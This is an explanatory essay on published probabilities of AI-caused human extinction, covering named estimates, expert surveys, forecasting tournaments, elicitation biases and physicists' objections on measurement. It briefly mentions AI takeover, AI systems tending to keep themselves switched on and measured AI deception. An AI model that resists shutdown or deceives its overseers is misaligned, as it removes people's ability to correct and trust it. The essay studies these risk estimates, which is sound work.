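# Probabilities of AI doom and the standards of measurement in physics

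## What is a p(doom), and who has published one?

A p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. AI researchers, company heads, forecasters and journalists give these figures in interviews, social media posts and surveys. Published values cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero.

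Physicists and other experimentalists often distrust these figures because a p(doom) usually comes without a model, an observed frequency or an error bar. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief that people should revise in light of evidence. They reply that a number is a legitimate way to state a belief about a one-off event, and more useful than a word such as "serious". Part of the disagreement arises because people use "p(doom)" for several different quantities.

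The programmer Tim Tyler apparently coined the term p(doom) in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum of the "rationalist" community, whose members try to reason in explicit probabilities. In 2010 he warned readers against asking about p(DOOM) at an organisation that was seeking their donations to save the world. Written uses from the following decade are hard to find, though the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in a published conversation in late 2021. It reached the public in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, began to warn about where the technology was heading. By December of that year the *New York Times* was explaining p(doom) to its business readers, and in 2024 an Australian rock band named its record label after it.

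Interest in p(doom) rose again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the study of whether AI systems will act as people intend), wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He was speaking for himself, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and later added that the risk from today's models is low.

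### Outcome, period and condition

Definitions of doom vary. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, takes it to mean extinction, while Field takes it to mean any "existential catastrophe", a wider category. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count as existential any outcome from which humanity could never recover its potential, including permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but still allow recovery. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the narrowest sense in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, where he speaks of literally everyone on the planet dying. Under that definition, someone who expects AI to kill 99.999% of people, leaving some 83,000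 of 8.3 billion alive, could truthfully report a p(doom) near zero.

One person can give quite different probabilities for different outcomes. In April 2023 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Newspapers reported the 50%, but a reader who saw only that figure would not know that he considered a takeover less likely.

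The period matters as much, and it is easy to get wrong when repeating a forecast. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead, and Shendruk, who argues against using such figures, restates the claim as one about 2030. Within days, a ten-year forecast had become one for about four years. Lengthening the period also changes the probability. If every decade carried the same 10% risk, the chance of getting through a century would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the p(doom) for the century would be about 65%.

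Then there is the condition. Some people state the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that somebody builds advanced AI, and others include the chance that nobody does. Suppose a person thinks that advanced AI, if it arrives, has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that it has a 50% chance of arriving in the period at issue. Without advanced AI there is no catastrophe of this kind, so the overall figure is the product of the two (the upright bar reads "given"):

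P(doom) = P(advanced AI) × P(doom | advanced AI) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

This person could publish either 20% or 10% while holding the same beliefs. An overall 10% could also come from someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if advanced AI is built, but sees only about a one in ten chance that anyone will build it.

People who give a p(doom) also usually don't say what they assume governments and companies will do. An unconditional figure already includes the speaker's guess about regulation, pauses and technical fixes. Someone who thinks unregulated development is extremely dangerous, but is confident that governments will step in, should give a low p(doom). Listeners may well take that figure as a reason for governments to stay out.

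### The named estimates

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put his p(doom) below 0.01% in April 2024 and called doom less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist who now works on machine learning, put his above 90% in April 2025. In a debate with the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark again said more than 90%, and Ball said less than 0.1%.

Lists of these figures give Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more than 95% and no date. His considered statement is the title of his 2025 book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is a conditional without a number. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* describes him as rejecting a percentage.

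The figures between these extremes need more explanation. In June 2024 Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, said his own impression of the danger was above 50%, but his estimate was 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of people less worried than he was. In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that nobody knows how to estimate it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that doesn't specify an outcome or a date.

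In July 2023, Bengio told Australia's ABC that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%, and he explained more of his reasoning than most people who publish a p(doom). He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a better-than-even chance that AI or its human users would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. Multiplying those two probabilities gives more than 25%, so some other consideration must have lowered his estimate.

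Current and former AI laboratory staff gave more figures in a series of video interviews in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the series, reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likened the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high.

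Differences in definition explain some of this spread, but probably not most of it. In the worked example, the condition changed the figure by a factor of two, and extending the period from a decade to a century changed it by a factor of six or seven. LeCun's and Yudkowsky's figures differ by a factor of more than 9,000, so the two would still disagree about the world on any shared definition.

Christiano has recently described the risk in words rather than numbers. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him on a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader may take that to mean 2% and another 40%. A number with a stated outcome and period would remove this ambiguity.

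### The surveys

Public figures who volunteer a p(doom) are a self-selected group. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research organisation AI Impacts instead collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median answer for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. The mean was much higher, at 14.4%, because a minority gave very large figures. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper on the survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

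AI Impacts collected responses to the successor survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the general question, which set no time limit. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and he concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

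The median thus doubled in fourteen months, though this may reflect only a small change of opinion. Respondents seem to favour round numbers, and if only 51% gave 10% or more, a few people moving from 10% to 5% would have pulled the median back down. The answers are also old for this field, since the researchers gave them well before the events of 2026 that brought p(doom) back into the news.

The median researcher's 10% and Hubinger's "more than 10%" are probabilities of different events. Hubinger's figure is for the death of every human being within ten years, while the researchers were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time.

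A third source is the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Its latest survey on AI risks ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Neither number is a p(doom), because such an event is much smaller than extinction, and a person could accept both numbers and still think extinction extremely unlikely. In late spring the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. That is much closer to doom, but on Grey and Segerie's scale it would count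 as catastrophic, not existential, if humanity could recover.

### What can stand behind a probability

When somebody states a probability of 10%, the number may rest on a count, on a calculation or on a judgement.

Counting gives a relative frequency, the share of comparable trials in which an outcome occurred. If 30 of 1,000 pumps of one design failed in their first year, the relative frequency of failure was 3%, and anyone with the maintenance records can check it. Counting requires a reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable to the event in question. Choosing one is fairly easy for pumps, but harder for AI because nobody has a record of worlds that built machines smarter than their makers. People have proposed the meeting of modern humans with Neanderthals, or the first governments to train standing armies and risk a coup. These classes would give different frequencies,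 and we can't determine which class is right by counting.

A model calculates a probability from stated assumptions. For example, we can calculate that two fair dice have a 1/36 probability of showing a double six before anyone throws them. An election forecaster takes the polls, assumes how wrong polls tend to be, simulates the election many times, and reports how often each candidate wins. The result is only as good as the assumptions, but a critic can see them, change one, and check how the result changes. Bengio's two inputs are part of such a model, but not a complete one.

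A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A person with a credence of 0.1 in a claim is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Philosophers of probability have long disagreed over whether such a number can be right or wrong for an event that happens only once. Nearly all published p(doom)s are credences. Portfolio notes that the AI Impacts results are expert judgements of an unprecedented risk and do not come from observed frequencies. A credence can still draw on counts and models, but it can also depend heavily on the speaker's judgement. Hinton had the same evidence for both of his figures, and moved from above 50% to between 10 and 20% by giving weight to other people's opinions.

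An error bar is an interval around an estimate, derived by a stated method, that indicates how far off the estimate may be. Jan Leike, who was then leading alignment work at OpenAI, gave a range of 10 to 90% in July 2023, but a range like this is not an error bar, because its ends are also judgements and no stated method fixes them. The middle half of the researchers in the December 2024 survey gave answers between 1% and 25%. That spread measures how much they disagree, not how far their estimates may be from the true risk. If most of them share a mistaken assumption, the true figure could lie well outside that interval, and surveying another thousand researchers who hold the same assumption would not reveal the error.

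## How much does the number depend on who is asked and how?

Every p(doom) in a survey comes from an elicitation, a procedure for turning a person's judgement into a number. One way to check a measuring instrument is to measure the same thing twice. If a bathroom scale shows 70 kg on tiles and 90 kg on carpet for the same person, at least one reading is wrong, even if we don't know the person's weight. We can check an elicitation similarly, by asking different groups the same question or asking one group the question in different words. Physicists count differences that come from the method as systematic uncertainty, which collecting more data of the same kind does not remove.

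### The 2022 tournament

One of the most elaborate attempts to elicit a probability of human extinction from AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction would produce good estimates that both groups could accept.

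Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams, read each other's reasons, argued and revised their numbers. Each team wrote up the strongest arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. The question on human extinction caused by AI defined it as any outcome where AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

It is hard to pay people for accuracy when the outcome won't be known until 2100. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive written reasons. The assumption is that someone who can predict informed opinion probably understands the subject well, but nobody has yet been able to check this for forecasts many decades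 ahead.

The median superforecaster put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Individual answers varied far more. AI experts' estimates for near-term extinction ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, as the pseudonymous blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*.

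Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal paper on the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as ideal Bayesians would. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions where no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

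A simpler explanation would be that the discussions were poor. About half of the experts (51%) dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and some participants complained that the debate was thin and spread over too many questions. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the sceptical group at about 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic but hardly converged, although Ezra Karger, who led the research, thinks they came to understand each other's arguments (interview in Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Even learning the answer to the most informative question they expected to be settled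 by 2030 would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The same 22 people disagreed much less when the researchers asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both groups also thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. So a good part of the 250-fold gap apparently comes from disagreement about when AI will become dangerous.

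The tournament's results on repeatability were mixed, because individuals gave much the same answer after months of argument but the two groups gave very different answers to the same question. A gauge with a stuck needle also shows the same value every time, so the stability of individuals' answers is weak evidence that they are accurate.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates for their probabilities as percentages. Their medians were close to the experts'. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked respondents to fill in the X in "a 1 in X chance". The medians for extinction by 2100 were as follows.

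| Group and format | Extinction from any cause | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| College graduates, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, "1 in X" after examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for any cause fell from 1 in 20 (5%) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. Writers sometimes mix the two pairs. titotal, for example, quotes the results correctly but then compares the 5% for any cause with the 1 in 30 million for AI.

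The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people who are unsure of a number give estimates closer to one they have just seen. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what share of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65, less than a twofold difference. An effect hundreds of thousands of times larger suggests that many of the graduates had no particular probability in mind. They may have thought "very unlikely" both times and written a number that seemed to fit that description in each format.

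The examples of lightning may have pushed the second set of answers far too low. According to those answers, the lightning death in the example is 50 times more likely than the end of humanity by 2100, which would be a remarkably confident view for people who had said 5% in the other format.

But percentages could be the format that distorts the answers. Most percentages we see in daily life are between 1 and 99, and someone who means one in a million has to write 0.0001%. Modesty can have the same effect. In an example from titotal, a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes his answer about 700 times too high.

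We can't tell from the experiment which format gives answers nearer the truth. We also can't tell whether the new format or the added examples made the difference, because the second survey introduced both at once. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested separating the two effects by showing one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds.

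The median for AI stayed roughly constant relative to the median for any cause, at two fifths of it in the first format and half in the second. This only compares medians, but it fits the idea that people can rank risks without a stable sense of their absolute size. The superforecasters and experts in the tournament also disagreed greatly on the size of AI risk, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an additional $10,000 on reducing existential risks.

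The experiment covered only the graduates, so it is unclear whether the format would affect specialists as strongly. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the change of format lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, both groups would end up near 1 in 300,000, and the eightfold gap between them would vanish. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

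There is some evidence that wording affects AI researchers too. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts put different versions of the extinction question to different respondents. Asked about "future AI advances" causing extinction or permanent disempowerment, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. In a consistent set of beliefs, the second probability can't be larger than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Describing a particular route to disaster probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The medians differ by a factor of two, which is far smaller than the graduates' shift, but the two AI Impacts versions also differed much less than the graduates' two formats did.

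### Who answers

A survey's result also depends on who takes it. In the tournament, 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and it has long treated the risk of human extinction from AI as a priority. The experts may have been worried because of what they knew, but they may also have become experts because they were worried. The medians are compatible with either explanation.

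Dropouts also change the figures, even if no one changes their mind. Among participants who completed the closing survey, the tournament medians for AI extinction by 2100 were 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% when dropouts are included.

Ordinary surveys lose far more people, and they do so before the first question. The 2022 edition of the AI Impacts survey had a response rate of about 17%. Suppose half of the respondents to such a survey give extinction at least a 10% chance. If all of the 83% who didn't respond would have given less, the true share among everyone invited is 8.5%. If they would all have given at least 10%, it is 91.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but we can't work out where the true share lies between them from the responses alone. Critics usually suspect that worried researchers are keener to reply, which would make the published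 medians too high. That is a reasonable guess, but testing it requires finding out what the non-respondents think.

Respondents also influence one another. The tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%. titotal describes how such a figure can spread when a prominent thinker offers it, others defer to it, and newcomers adopt it as the moderate position. If the thinker had said 0.1%, that might now be the moderate position. A larger survey would not remove an error that respondents had copied from one source.

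Experts may also disagree because the sceptics don't know the arguments, a possibility Field examined in a survey. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, two thirds of them from academic researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and gave no probabilities. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. About 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to agree that the risks are overstated.

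Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation he found is weak, at −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in the answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave respondents one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This result doesn't support his explanation, though years of reading could still have an effect.

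In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physics lecturer Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%.

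These 89 people had chosen to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people in the room. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection. They also say that people may have felt some pressure, even in an anonymous poll, to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was also one of the two researchers.

The form of the question probably raised the numbers too. Kestin and Soares took the wording from AI Impacts but told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven ranges instead of a blank. Five of the ranges lay above 20%. The lowest was "under 5%", so people who thought 4% and people who thought one in a million had to tick the same box. The ranges also exaggerate the change in the median, which could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle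 of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

The people who changed their estimates were mostly newcomers. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it, which is too few to mean much. Together with the tournament, this suggests that a p(doom) is easy to change when a person first forms it and hard to change later. Familiarity with the arguments had no significant relation to the estimates people brought to the event, which weakens Field's account a little.

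### Structured elicitation

Risk analysts in other fields have met these problems when estimating the chances of events such as reactor accidents and volcanic eruptions. They use structured expert elicitation, a family of procedures meant to limit the influence of wording and group pressure. An analyst defines the quantity exactly, trains the experts to express uncertainty, questions them separately before any discussion, and records their reasons. The 2022 tournament followed much of this practice.

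The mathematician Roger Cooke added a way to decide how much each expert's answer should count. Along with the real questions, the analyst asks test questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a 90% range, which the truth should fall below only 5% of the time and above only 5% of the time.

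The analyst then computes two scores for each expert. The calibration score measures how well the expert's stated probabilities fit the true answers. Suppose an expert gives 90% ranges for ten test questions, and the truth falls inside only four of them. If the expert were well calibrated, a result that bad would happen by chance about once in 7,000 times, so the expert is almost certainly overconfident and receives a very low score. Cooke's actual test also uses the expert's middle estimates. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by making every range very wide. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, regardless of fame or seniority, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a set threshold.

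No published p(doom) seems to have been produced with Cooke's method. The AI Impacts surveys and the tournament's headline figures weight every respondent equally. The tournament also included short-range questions that could serve as tests, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. But superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so weights based on those questions might not favour either group's estimate of extinction.

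The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction, so weighting people by these reciprocal scores would lower the estimate. But the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have known their colleagues better.

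Cooke's test questions also have to resemble the question of interest. An expert can be good at estimating next year's spending on AI training but unable to tell a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance. Testing that ability directly would take a great many questions, because if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave each of 100,000 events a 1 in 100,000 chance, only one would happen on average.

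## What do physicists and other experimentalists object to?

Experimentalists usually ask where a number came from before they argue about its size. We can set out their objection to p(doom) as a short argument:

1. A probability deserves trust only if it comes from observed frequencies, from a tested model, or from a person with a record of accuracy on similar questions.
2. No p(doom) has any of these behind it.
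3. A p(doom) is therefore a report of the speaker's state of mind, not a measurement of the danger.

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), give one of the most detailed versions of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask readers to imagine that the two of them had predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take that figure seriously without asking for evidence, and they think people should treat a p(doom) the same way.

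They call an estimate inductive if it is based on past cases, deductive if based on a model, and subjective if based on the forecaster's judgement. A sceptic can accept a subjective estimate only by trusting the forecaster, perhaps because the forecaster has been right before.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has yet justified any particular probability of AI doom, though they accept that this could change and don't object in principle to giving a one-off event a probability. They object to using such figures in public policy, because they think a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people an explanation. When they republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its regular survey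 of AI experts.

### Past cases and models

Inductive estimates become less reliable as the past cases become less like the event in question. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that good enough for selling insurance. In 2015, when people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left it. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock suggested comparing a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.

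To estimate the risk from AI, people have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these comparisons helps us judge the main unknowns, which are whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Gold (2026), an engineer who builds computing infrastructure for AI, objects to Hubinger's figure on similar grounds in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one.

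A lack of precedent doesn't rule out a good estimate, though. A commenter on the LessWrong post *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that people who understand physics and geology could work out what would happen if a giant object hit a planet, even if they had never seen it happen. They might get it wrong. So the lack of past cases matters mainly when there is no tested model to use instead.

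Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as their example of an extinction risk that we can estimate with a model. Nobody has seen an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as the energy rises, and extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. If an impact of a certain energy happens once a year, and every tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer, then an impact with a million times that energy should happen about once in a million years, a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per century. Researchers also use data from nuclear weapons tests, and a few physical assumptions, to calculate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe by raising enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture.

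Extending a trend in this way is only as reliable as the reason for believing that the trend continues. titotal uses terrorism to show how unreliable it can be even when data are plentiful. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and found that the deaths followed a power law, a pattern in which attacks become rarer by a constant factor each time the number of deaths goes up tenfold. Extending this trend to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number very seriously. The trend holds over about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and would have to continue for another seven. The exponent, which sets how steeply the trend falls, also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the 50 years. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the result by a factor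 of 10 to the power of 10.5 (1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

The risk from asteroids is easier to estimate because the same laws of motion govern small and large rocks, and because astronomers can count many of the large ones directly. Nobody has comparable laws or counts for AI. titotal thinks that AI has caused too few deaths so far to give a good trend, and that any trend would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about.

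Researchers have models for parts of the problem. Some estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the human brain, and by making further assumptions about how much the brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much weaker than the ones behind the asteroid estimate. They also point out that such models have no bearing on whether people would keep control of the AI.

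AI and asteroids also differ in the role of human choices. We can calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth if nobody acts, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that AI has no such baseline, because without human action there is no AI. We also can't cleanly separate AI development from safety work, since companies make their systems more controllable to sell them. But the contrast is less sharp if we ask about extinction as well as impacts. titotal notes that we have no reliable way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect a large asteroid, so a "p(asteroid doom)" would also depend partly on judgement.

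### Judgement without a record

Without past cases or a tested model, forecasters have to use their own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the participants' written reasons and concluded that they weren't using quantitative models, especially for the chance of a bad outcome once powerful AI exists. They give examples of speculation, such as an AI that lowers global temperatures because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. They see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

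*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), compares people who estimate p(doom) to a roomful of cardiologists who study the same scans and put a patient's probability of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%. The patient would be right to distrust them, but still wouldn't know whether the heart was healthy. The objection applies as much to LeCun's very low figure as to Yudkowsky's very high one, so someone who accepts it can't conclude that the risk is small.

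A forecaster's good record on other questions would make their probability of AI doom more credible if the skill carried over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Most of us wouldn't believe it, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. They also argue that the usual scoring methods hardly penalise people who exaggerate very small risks.

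Bayesians could accept much of this and still reject the word "only" in the first step of the argument. A person can have relevant evidence without a count, a tested model or a record, and a probability is one way to summarise their judgement of that evidence. But other people then cannot tell how good the summary is, which is a serious fault in a number they are supposed to use.

Scribner tells readers that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing everyone, but many listeners may not realise this. A bare percentage can easily sound like a scientific result. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand inside an AI laboratory for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a 10% chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe.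 They would probably assume that Boeing's engineers had run tests.

### Can anything refute a 30% estimate?

Critics also say that a p(doom) is unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could prove it wrong. The Cosmos Institute essay uses the example of a p(doom) of 30%. Whoever gave that figure can point to the 70% chance of a good outcome if AI goes well, or to the 30% if AI causes a catastrophe. The essay's title comes from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who called a paper "not even wrong" because its main claim was so far from any evidence that nobody could prove it false.

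The essay's example of a good probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, anyone with the same records could have shown he was wrong.

But a single outcome can't refute any probability strictly between 0 and 1, including a physicist's. Suppose a physicist says that a radioactive atom has a 30% chance of decaying within an hour. Whether or not it decays, the physicist can say that the outcome is consistent with the estimate, as can someone who gives a p(doom). The physicist can test the figure only because there are many identical atoms, just as Graunt needed many children to test his. Out of a million atoms, about 300,000 should decay within the hour, and chance will hardly ever move the count by more than 1,500, so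 a count of 310,000 would show that 30% was wrong.

A single outcome can still count for or against an estimate, despite the Cosmos Institute essay's claim that no observation could settle a disagreement between a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50%. Suppose both figures cover the same ten years, and humanity survives them. Survival had a 5% chance under the first estimate and a 50% chance under the second, so it favours the second by ten to one. That isn't proof, but most people would probably stop listening to the person who said 95%.

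This test works less well for lower estimates. Survival would favour an estimate of 1% over one of 30% by only 0.99/0.7, or about 1.4 to one. Extinction would favour the 30% estimate by thirty to one, but no one would be alive to make the comparison. The test also needs an end date, and many published estimates don't have one.

The complaint makes more sense if it is about the lack of comparable cases. The Cosmos Institute essay accepts that a probability for a single event can be useful when it belongs to a series. When a superforecaster gives a ceasefire a 17% chance, we can check whether about 17% of the other events they gave that chance happened, but we can't do this with extinctions.

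Predictions that we can check along the way could partly make up for this. Nobody will see the Sun become a red giant for billions of years, but astronomers trust the prediction because they have tested the same theory on many other stars, observed at different stages of life. The Cosmos Institute essay gives an example from COVID-19. Epidemiologists fed early measurements, such as how many patients needed hospital treatment, into models and compared the results with actual deaths. Someone who said in early 2020 that the disease killed 10% of the people it infected, instead of 1%, would soon have found out they were wrong.

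AI researchers also have early measurements, such as how often an AI system behaves deceptively or how often a safety technique fails. But nobody has a tested way to turn these results into a probability of extinction, so a person can accept every result and keep the same p(doom). The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller study ran into this problem when they looked for questions whose answers could narrow their disagreement by 2030.

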